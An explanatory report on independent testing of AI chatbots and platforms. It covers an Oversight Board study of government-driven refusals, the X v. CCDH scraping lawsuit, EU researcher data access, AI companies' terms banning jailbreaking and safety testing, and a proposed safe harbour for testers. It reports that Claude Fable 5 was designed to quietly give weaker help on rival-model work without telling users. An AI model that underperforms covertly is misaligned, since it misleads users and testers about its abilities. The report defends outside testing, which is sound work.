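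The Board tested models through a programming interface, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters turned off, and says its tests did not reproduce what an app user would experience. Press coverage did not make the difference between the tested models and the apps clear. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, opens by describing what Anthropic's chatbot would do. The Associated Press was still seeking replies from several AI companies when the story appeared.

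Meta pays for the Board through a trust that it cannot revoke, and separate trustees decide how to spend the money. The Board says it analysed Meta's model in exactly the same way as the others and that Meta had no role in the research. It also commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors, a consultancy.

The results support the Board's account. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the larger gaps in the table, and a body trying to protect Meta could have left it out or chosen a subject where it did better. But the Board may have its own interest in the result. It urges AI companies to disclose government requests and to tell users when a law is the reason for a refusal, much as it has long urged Meta to do. If AI companies adopted its approach, its influence would extend well beyond Meta.

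### Safeguards against a tester's interest

Readers can check a tester's work if the tester publishes enough of it, even though they can't measure the tester's motives. The Oversight Board published all its request templates and its rules for counting refusals, but only a selection of the answers. The full set would be useful for checking an apparent mistake in its report. One table shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing 25% of the flyer and limerick requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other permissive places, although the text says it refused none.

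Those two figures average 7% across the five permissive places, which is the rate the text gives for DeepSeek-V3. The other Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI rows also match the text if the table lists the names in the wrong order. If so, anyone relying on the table would blame Google for refusals by a Chinese company's model. A rival or an academic with the raw answers could quickly settle the question.

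To stop companies from tuning their products to the questions, testers can publish them only after the test is over and keep some back for the next round.

Blind grading stops a grader from favouring or punishing a particular company. The broadcasters graded blind, but they could also have mixed in answers written by journalists. If graders had found significant issues in 15% of the human answers, the 45% for the assistants would still look bad, but less extraordinary. Having two people grade each answer independently, as the Board did with its sample of 390, would also show how much the grades depend on who gives them.

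Advance registration can stop a tester from choosing the most striking figure after seeing the results, which neither blind grading nor publication does. The tester deposits the questions, the scoring rule and the main measure with a registry before starting, so that any later change is visible. The broadcasters could have committed in advance to a headline based on either the measure that produced 45% or the one that produced 20%. A registry would also reveal tests that someone began but never published, perhaps because the product did well. The entry should stay sealed until the test is finished, because a public entry would warn the company.

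Registration would also show whether the Board had planned all six of its main comparisons between restrictive and permissive places, and which one it considered the main test. Three comparisons were of refusals and three were of opinions. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test by luck. A common correction divides the 5% by six, giving a threshold of about 0.8%. The difference in refusals to write flyers and limericks passes easily. Two other findings, that models more often favoured supporting permissive governments and more often advised against protesting restrictive ones, have p-values of 3% and 2%, so they pass the usual test but not the corrected one.

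The best answer to a conflict of interest is for someone else to repeat the test, especially someone with different interests. An auditor paid by an AI company has a reason to find few faults, so a fault reported by a publisher would be much more credible if such an auditor confirmed it. The counts of Grok's images were persuasive partly because several separate organisations found the same broad pattern.

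The Board's study has some support of this kind. The Associated Press story also describes research by American academics, published in *Nature* in May 2026, which found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect the answers of American models. ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said the answer depended on the definition when asked in Chinese. These findings make the Board's concern more plausible, but the academics did not repeat its test of flyers and limericks.

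A test can be repeated exactly only while the product still exists. The Board recorded the version of each model, so another tester can request the same version through a programming interface until the company withdraws it. The broadcasters tested the apps that people use, and nobody outside the companies can now test the free ChatGPT as it was in May 2025.

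## X's ban on scraping in a California court and before the EU

Researchers need thousands of posts to count what people post on a social network, and they usually collect them by scraping, which means automatically copying data from a website. X's terms of use forbid scraping without the company's permission. In the United States, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over scraping in 2023, more than two years before the centre counted Grok's images. In the European Union, the ban contributed to a fine on X, because European law gives some researchers a right to the data.

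### What the centre collected

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and restored many banned accounts. The centre studied ten of them, using SNScrape, a tool that works through Twitter's own search function, to collect 9,615 public tweets. Its February 2023 report, *Toxic Twitter*, described this method and estimated that the ten accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

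The centre also used data from Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media for paying customers under a licence from X. The centre was not a customer, and X alleged that it had logged in with the credentials of one, the European Climate Foundation. The centre used the data in a 2021 report on opponents of COVID vaccines and in a 2022 article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech had fallen.

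X sued on 31 July 2023, claiming that the centre's American arm had scraped tweets in breach of the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019. A separate claim, under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, concerned only the Brandwatch data. In two more claims, X accused the centre of causing Brandwatch to break its contract with X.

According to X, at least eight advertisers stopped spending after seeing the centre's publications, and at least five companies shelved planned campaigns. X claimed losses of "at least tens of millions of dollars". It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the centre had published something false.

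### Why the judge dismissed the case

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole suit on 25 March 2024. In the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he assumed X's factual allegations were true, as a judge must at that stage, and considered whether they gave X a valid claim.

The contract claim failed because of the damages. In California, someone who breaks a contract generally owes compensation only for losses the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made it. Breyer cited an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft a week late to the builder of its replacement. The mill's owner could not recover his lost profits because he had not told the carrier that the mill could not run without the shaft.

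When the centre joined Twitter in 2019, it could not have known that Musk would buy the company, restore banned accounts and lose advertisers after the centre wrote about those accounts. X replied that its terms warn users that its policies may change. Breyer answered that this reasoning would make any policy change foreseeable and so remove the foreseeability requirement.

He also found that the First Amendment barred the damages. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Courts don't let plaintiffs avoid this test by bringing a different claim for the same harm to their reputation.

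Breyer compared X's claim with earlier cases about undercover investigations. In one, the television network ABC secretly filmed how the supermarket chain Food Lion handled food, and an appeals court refused to let the chain recover the sales it lost after the broadcast. In another, anti-abortion activists secretly filmed staff at Planned Parenthood's conferences. Planned Parenthood could recover the cost of protecting its staff and keeping out future intruders, because it would probably have spent that money even if the activists had not published the videos.

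Like Food Lion's lost sales, X's lost advertising resulted from publication rather than from how the information was gathered. X's lawyer conceded at the hearing that X had claimed no damages it would have suffered if the centre had scraped the tweets and then discarded them.

X then asked to amend its claim to include a different kind of loss. It said its staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating the centre's access to its data, and that new defences against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. These losses did not depend on what the centre had published, so they avoided the free-speech problem. But Breyer did not believe that the centre could have foreseen them either. The centre had collected public tweets through Twitter's own search tool, in numbers too small to strain the servers, and had described its method in its report. Breyer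 refused the amendment and concluded that X had sued to punish the centre for its criticism.

A California law allowed Breyer to end the case early. It lets a judge strike out a claim that targets speech on a public issue, unless the plaintiff shows that the claim will probably succeed. Breyer treated the data collection as newsgathering, which the law protects along with publication.

The ruling protects testers less than its tone suggests. Breyer did not decide whether the centre had broken the ban on scraping, or whether a court should enforce the ban against researchers. He also distinguished the centre's small collection from commercial scraping, which can slow a website down. X had accused the data company Bright Data of scraping and selling millions of its records, but it lost that suit in May 2024, partly on copyright grounds, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright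 Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). A researcher whose software overloaded a site could still owe damages.

Being sued can also ruin a small organisation, even if it eventually wins. Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or moved elsewhere. Over half of those interviewed said they feared a lawsuit. X had created another obstacle in 2023 by ending free research access to its programming interface.

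### The arguments on appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that Breyer had turned an ordinary contract dispute about "data security" into a free-speech case. According to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*, X also argued that the centre was not gathering news but was an activist group trying to damage X's business. In a later filing, quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X called its claims "vanilla" and said it wanted compensation for economic losses, not for harm to its reputation.

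The centre replied that the suit was really about its critical reports. It accused X of suing critics to silence them, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*.

The civil-liberties groups ACLU, Electronic Frontier Foundation and Knight First Amendment Institute supported the centre and went further than Breyer had. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), they argued that even if X had suffered losses it could recover, the court should refuse to enforce the ban against research in the public interest. California courts won't enforce a contract when a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. For example, one court refused to enforce a promise not to report a securities violation to the authorities. The groups also argued that scraping only speeds up what a person could do by hand, and quoted an earlier judge who compared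 it to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes.

X is right that someone can break a contract without publishing anything, and that a contract binds activists as much as anyone else. But it has not explained how it would have lost the advertising money if the centre had published nothing. Its security argument is weak for tweets that anyone could read. The argument is stronger against the use of another organisation's login, even though Breyer found that X had shown no technical harm from that use.

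The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of X's arguments, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had not ruled by early December, and the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists the case as awaiting a decision. If the judges uphold the dismissal only on the question of damages, the ban will stay in X's terms and researchers still won't know whether a court would enforce it.

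X has since changed its terms in ways that could help it in a future case. In November 2024 it set damages of $15,000 per million posts for people who collect more than a million in a day. Stating the sum in advance makes it foreseeable, though 9,615 tweets would fall far below the limit. X also required future lawsuits over its terms to be filed in Texas courts, where researchers might not have California's protection for speech.

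### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

Breaking a contract is not a crime, so the company has to sue, and if it wins it normally gets money or an order to stop. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a criminal law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and people who break it can go to prison. If exceeding authorised access included breaking a website's terms, a researcher who opened an account under a false name could face prosecution.

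In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create fake employers and job applicants on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' software discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms banned false accounts, so the academics asked a court whether the plan would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that it would not, and dismissed the case because they no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling helps a reporter who poses as a 13-year-old to test a chatbot, but other courts don't have to follow it.

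The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A Georgia police sergeant had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose, and the court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by entering files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. A tester with a valid account therefore doesn't commit this crime merely by using the account for an investigation the company dislikes.

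But the court expressly left open whether only technical barriers, such as a password, can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. That matters for testers who try to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Getting a chatbot to write something it should refuse seems different from breaking into a protected file, because the tester is still using the chat window open to every customer. Getting it to reveal another customer's data would be much riskier.

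*Van Buren* also helped the centre in the Brandwatch part of its case. A company can sue under the act only if it has lost at least $5,000, and the Supreme Court had described such losses as costs caused by harm to computers or data. Breyer found no such harm, because the data was intact and was on servers used by Brandwatch rather than X. Lawyers' fees did not count as a loss. Prosecutors do not face this limit, since unauthorised access can be a crime even if nobody loses money. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy is easier to change than the act itself.

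In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court lifted the order because the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges treated the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who use such assistants.

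The decision could help a research group that gives volunteers software that records, on their own computers, what a service shows them. It offers less help to a group that runs the software itself, because that group is then the user. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, warned that this leaves users exposed to legal claims, and that a company that gives them more help might itself count as accessing the site.

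Testers who keep going after a company tells them to stop take a greater risk. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, which had users' permission to collect their data from Facebook but continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop and tried to block it. The judges in Amazon's case distinguished it from that ruling but did not overturn the ruling.

Scraping can breach a contract even if it doesn't violate computer-crime law. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that the analytics company hiQ probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

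### Who can get data under EU law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to provide data, whereas American researchers mostly have to defend what they have already collected. The article applies to online platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. X has been designated since 2023.

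Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, such as posts that anyone can see. They can work for a university or a non-profit organisation and don't have to be based in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than they need. They may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, harm to children and threats to elections. The company must then provide access without undue delay, in real time if technically possible.

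Data that the public can't see, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users, requires approval from a regulator:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in the company's European home country, which for X is Ireland. A regulator in the researcher's own country can make a first assessment.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher meets the conditions for public data, belongs to a research organisation and has promised to publish the results free of charge.
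3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the company a formal request for the data.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
5. The regulator decides on the company's objection within another 15 days.

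Researchers have been able to use this second route only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A journalist at a commercial newspaper would struggle to qualify, but some campaign groups can, if they carry out scientific research on a non-profit basis.

The rule for public data is open to more people but gives the company more control, because no regulator reviews an application before the company responds. A company has some reason to check applicants carefully, since a business collecting material to train an AI model could call itself a research project. But it can also use those checks to delay or turn away its critics.

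### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, the first fine under the act. It found that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data, kept an inadequate public database of advertisements, and misled users by selling the blue tick that had once shown that Twitter had verified an account.

On research, the Commission objected to both X's application process and its terms, which forbade eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. The clause that X had tried to enforce in California was therefore part of a breach of the law in Europe. The decision protects only people who meet the act's conditions, so it would not help a company that wanted the same tweets to sell advertising.

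X challenged the decision before the EU's General Court in February 2026, accusing the Commission of a superficial investigation, procedural errors and bias. Such cases often take about two years. An appeal does not by itself suspend the decision, and X had 90 working days to submit a plan for improving its advertising database and researchers' access. It is unclear how much access has improved since. The number of applications X accepts and the time researchers wait for data would show this better than the plan.

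### American government pressure on researchers

The US government has taken the opposite side from the Commission. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to force American platforms to censor views they opposed. Ahmed, who lives legally in the United States, sued, and two days after the announcement a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. Earlier that year the FTC had demanded documents from Media Matters, an American media watchdog that X had also sued over its research. The agency said it was investigating whether advertisers and advocacy groups had illegally coordinated boycotts.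 In August 2025 another federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and the FTC appealed. Both rulings were preliminary, but the disputes show that researchers can face pressure from a government as well as from the company they study.

### What carries over to chatbots

The free-speech part of Breyer's ruling would apply equally if a chatbot company sued a newspaper over customers lost after a critical story. The part about foreseeable losses might not protect a journalist who opens an account to expose a chatbot's faults. That journalist can easily foresee that the company may lose business, whereas the centre had accepted Twitter's terms years before it planned its report. Whether courts would enforce AI companies' terms against such a journalist is a separate question.

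Chatbot testers also have more trouble than scrapers avoiding a company's terms of service. In a 2024 case that Meta brought against Bright Data, a federal judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public data while logged out. A chatbot tester normally needs an account, especially to test paid features or memory. The AI company can close that account without going to court, which may end an investigation long before a judge could consider the dispute.

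The EU rule for public data is little help in auditing chatbots, because most conversations with them are private. Posts by Grok's account on X are an exception. They are public and on a designated platform, so qualifying researchers can request them. AI features inside a designated search engine can also fall under the act, and in 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about those in Bing.

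ChatGPT is harder to classify. The act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. But ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI reported that this feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Article 40 would apply only if the Commission designated it, and in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to do so. Designating only the search feature could leave researchers without a right of access to the conversations that worry them most, such as when a lonely teenager asks for advice and the chatbot doesn't search the web.

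### Records of real conversations

Researchers need these records to find out how often something happens. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, an estimate researchers can't confirm with test accounts.

Checking it would require only the conversations of a random sample of about 144,000 users, which would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.15% to within 0.02 percentage points. But only about 216 people in the sample would have shown such signs, and software would have to find them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would add more than 1,400 false alarms. To sort these out, someone would have to read the flagged conversations, which are the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

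People can still be identified from their data after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A conversation with a chatbot can reveal much more, including details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to share them.

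Volunteers can share their own records. Academics gathered about a million conversations for a collection called WildChat by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record and publish their chats. Researchers could also ask ordinary customers to download their chat histories and donate them. This respects users' choice, but people with something painful or embarrassing in their history are probably less likely to volunteer.

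To measure how often something happens, a better arrangement would keep the conversations on secure computers and let approved researchers run their analysis there. They could take away statistics, such as the share of conversations about self-harm in which the chatbot offered a helpline, but no text. A small trained team could read the minimum needed to check the analysis software for mistakes. The regulator would have to make sure that the company had not first removed conversations that reflected badly on it. The EU's procedure for non-public data could support this arrangement for any chatbot that the Commission designates.

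An American court has already ordered large-scale access to AI conversations, though for a different purpose. In January 2026, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and that disclosure would invade its users' privacy. The judge found that removing the details and restricting who could see the records protected users enough. The publishers obtained the conversations to look for copies of their articles, and the court's restrictions prevent them from using the records to report on how ChatGPT treats people in distress.

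## What AI companies' terms forbid and the proposal for a safe harbour

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts its terms of use, and the leading companies' terms forbid much of what outside testers do. A company that objects to a test can close the tester's account. In 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith. The main argument against it is that criminals would claim its protection too.

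### What five companies forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. Anthropic's were the longest and most specific, followed by OpenAI's. DeepSeek's were a short, loosely organised list. Google spread its rules over several documents, which made it hard to tell which applied to its Gemini chatbot.

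All five companies banned using their products to incite violence or hatred, or to endanger children. All but xAI also specifically banned content that bullies or humiliates people. These rules are aimed at people who want such content, but a tester can only find out whether a chatbot will produce it by asking for it. A December 2024 version of Google's policy said the company might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

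OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, contain the plainest rule on testing. They ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either. OpenAI may have meant the ban on unsolicited testing for people who use ChatGPT to probe somebody else's system, but the wording also covers a journalist who tests ChatGPT. The company allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", as long as nobody uses the results to train a rival model. A tester can therefore measure how well ChatGPT does arithmetic, but it is much less clear whether they can test how it answers a suicidal teenager.

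An archived version of Anthropic's terms forbids "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". The hacking section of Anthropic's usage policy exempts security research that the system's owner has authorised or that falls within a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. This exception protects a security firm that uses Claude to test a client's website, but it would protect someone testing Claude itself only if Anthropic had agreed to the test.

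Testers often need to try jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Stanford HAI's brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) noted that the companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to American national security. X added a similar rule in January 2026. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, X's new terms count attempts to bypass platform controls through jailbreaking or "prompt engineering" as misuse. Prompt engineering usually means wording a request carefully, so X could apply the clause very widely. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised images from Grok, so the clause would have done little to prevent them.

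OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual customers, forbid extracting answers automatically. Its business agreement forbids extracting data except as the service permits, which can allow bulk queries through the programming interface. A tester who wants thousands of answers therefore has to either use that interface, which can behave quite differently from the app, or type every question by hand. xAI's *Terms of Service* from June 2025, since replaced, also banned using bots.

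OpenAI and xAI have banned reverse engineering, or working out how a product is built. OpenAI's ban covers attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services. Under a strict reading, that could include testing whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

OpenAI can suspend or close an account if the user breaks its rules or if the use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". A critical news story could harm OpenAI, so a wary tester might read the second condition as a threat. Suspended users can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI's own support team.

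Several of OpenAI's rules would affect tests of the kinds that outsiders have carried out on other companies' products.

| OpenAI's rule | A test it could stop |
|---|---|
| Users must register with accurate information | An adult poses as a 13-year-old |
| No automatic extraction of answers from the app | Software asks the app for the same advice under 1,000 different names |
| No "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" | A tester checks whether the chatbot refuses such role-play |
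| No attempts to discover underlying components | A tester tries to find out which model answered |
| No circumventing safeguards | A tester checks how well the safeguards hold up |

A tester may also have to contest a decision far from home. Davidson and colleagues found that xAI sent disputes to Texas and DeepSeek sent them to Hangzhou. However, DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, and it cannot suspend someone who runs a copy on their own computer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) observed that researchers favoured Meta's downloadable Llama models for the same reason. Testing a downloaded copy examines only the model, though, and not the app that customers use.

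### Claude Fable 5 and rules against rival models

Companies also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's technical report on its Fable 5 model, which describes using Claude to develop competing models as a breach of the terms. A complaint in June 2026 that the terms barred work on open models, which anyone can download, overstated this rule. The rule allows work on open models that don't compete with Claude, but a researcher building a capable one would have reason to worry.

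The way Anthropic enforced the rule caused testers more trouble than the rule itself. When users asked Fable 5 for help developing advanced language models, it could, by design, give less effective help without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and later decided to make the limits visible.

Anthropic was already passing some requests about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the hidden limits the damaging part of the release but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible ones. A tester can record a visible switch and leave the older model's answers out of the results. With a hidden limit, the tester would report that Fable 5 was bad at a task when Anthropic had held it back.

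### Suspensions and threats

The best-documented suspension is that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In January 2024 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published evidence that Midjourney, an image generator, produced pictures that closely resembled copyrighted films. Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. According to Longpre and colleagues, such suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult because the company blocks credit cards and email addresses. Southen co-wrote their proposal, so this is partly his own version of events.

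Midjourney also changed its terms to warn customers that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues treat the change as a deterrent to research on copyright, and it would be odd for a company to make users pay for showing that its image generator copies. Midjourney has since removed the passage. Meta's licence for Llama 2 included a less blunt deterrent, ending a user's right to the model if they used its outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

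The New York Times faced a more public accusation after it sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence that its work had been copied.

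OpenAI has a fair point about frequency, as Meta did about the Journal's tests. If the Times needed many attempts to get its examples, they don't show that ordinary customers often receive copied articles. But they show that the model could reproduce the text, and "hacking" is a strange word for typing questions into a public product. The Times could afford lawyers to answer OpenAI's accusation, whereas a freelance reporter might have dropped the story.

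Nobody has counted how often companies suspend testers. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the anonymity of the researchers involved. They also found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. Their evidence came from informal conversations with people who had chosen to do this research, so it leaves out anyone who decided against it and can't be used to estimate what share of testers have been suspended.

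### Whether a court would enforce the terms

As of 2025, no AI company had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that companies have held back because they might lose. Peter Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton who also worked on the safe-harbour proposal, and Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford.

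Their argument starts with copyright. A company that owns the copyright in a program can license it on conditions and sue anyone who copies it without meeting them. AI companies probably have no such copyright in their models' output or weights, because American law doesn't protect text that no human wrote, and the weights are numbers produced by an automated process. OpenAI also transfers to its customers whatever rights it has in ChatGPT's answers.

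That leaves ordinary contract law. Courts usually enforce terms that a customer accepted by clicking a button, so a tester with an account has probably made a binding contract. But federal copyright law can override state contract law when a company uses a contract to restrict copying of material that copyright doesn't protect. American appeals courts disagree about how far this principle goes. Henderson and Lemley expect it to apply most strongly to bans on building rival models, which may also break competition law.

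This helps safety testers less than the article's title suggests. A ban on getting round safeguards has little to do with copying, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow rules against harmful use may survive. A company would still struggle to prove that a test had cost it money, as X did when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but the company could instead ask a judge to order the tester to stop. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes but allow the company to seek such an order from a court.

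AI companies also have a selfish reason not to sue researchers. They trained their models on material from other websites, many of which now forbid this in their terms. If a company persuaded a judge to enforce its terms against a researcher, it would strengthen the case of websites that want to enforce their own terms against it.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, which could help reporters. If a reader gives a newspaper the transcript of a disturbing conversation with a chatbot, the newspaper has not promised the AI company anything. The company might still have a claim if the newspaper asked the reader to break the terms.

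### Why suspension works without a court

If a company closes an account during an investigation, the tester can't finish the remaining questions or check earlier answers. Academics have more to lose, since they may need the same account for other research. Someone using a chatbot for fraud can open a new account under another false name, which an honest researcher may be unwilling to do.

Testers also change their behaviour to avoid trouble. Longpre and colleagues report that some choose milder subjects, such as problems with text rather than more offensive images. Others share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts, so the public doesn't see the findings and they are harder for others to check. Many wait to see what happens to the first person who tries a new kind of test.

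Threats can have the same effect even if they have no legal basis. Henderson and Lemley write, without giving names or numbers, that companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaching the terms by copying a model's abilities into another one. If a researcher receives such a threat, their university's lawyers might well tell them to stop.

### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

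Testers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law that forbids breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. If a model has memorised parts of copyrighted books, a company might argue that its safeguards are a lock on those books and that jailbreaking the model breaks the lock.

The US Copyright Office can recommend exemptions to this law every three years. In 2023 it received a petition to exempt research into bias in generative AI. The Justice Department supported the exemption in April 2024, but the office refused it later that year. According to Henderson and Lemley, the office reasoned that getting round a model's safeguards does not count as breaking a lock under section 1201, so researchers did not need an exemption.

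The refusal therefore still helps testers, who can cite the office's view if a company sues, although a judge could disagree. An AI company would also find such a suit awkward, since it would have to say that its model contains copyrighted books while telling judges in other cases that it doesn't. Even a full exemption would not have prevented a company from closing a tester's account. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027.

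### What the safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, along with an open letter that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed. They asked AI companies to promise testers protection from both lawsuits and account loss. They argued that either promise alone would be inadequate, because a tester who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose their account.

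The legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith. The company would treat their testing as authorised under computer-crime law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, and it would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It would also run a fair appeals process and could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its business.

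In return, testers would have to follow published rules. They would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming other users, and report flaws promptly. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it, and delete their copies. They would also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal.

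The proposed safe harbour would cover research into any chatbot behaviour that the company's own rules forbid, including hateful or abusive output. Most existing safe harbours cover only traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets a stranger into someone's account. They would protect a person who found a way to read another customer's chats, but not one who found that the chatbot encouraged self-harm.

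A company can't promise immunity from prosecution, for example over illegal images of children. Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments for clear guidance on testing that might produce illegal material.

### Who would judge good faith

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gives a critic little protection, because the company can withdraw its promise after seeing the results. Longpre and colleagues' most important condition was that companies give up this discretion.

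Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a court would make the final decision if the company sued. One of the proposal's two options for accounts was that a university, public body or non-profit could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys to the programming interface. That institution would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's data.

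Alternatively, the company could keep suspending accounts as it saw fit but commit to an appeals process with published criteria and, ideally, an independent reviewer. This would be easier for a company to accept, but it would leave the tester without access until the appeal ended, and AI products can change a great deal within weeks.

Davidson and colleagues propose a variation, a standard "research use" clause that every company could add to its terms. It would permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including on sensitive subjects. The oversight requirement would suit universities, which have ethics boards, better than newspapers, which mostly rely on editors and lawyers.

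### Which companies have adopted it

OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and adopted part of it before publication, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. A reporter would struggle to qualify under the academic category. OpenAI's current usage policies don't mention the safe harbour, and their ban on unsolicited safety testing seems to contradict it.

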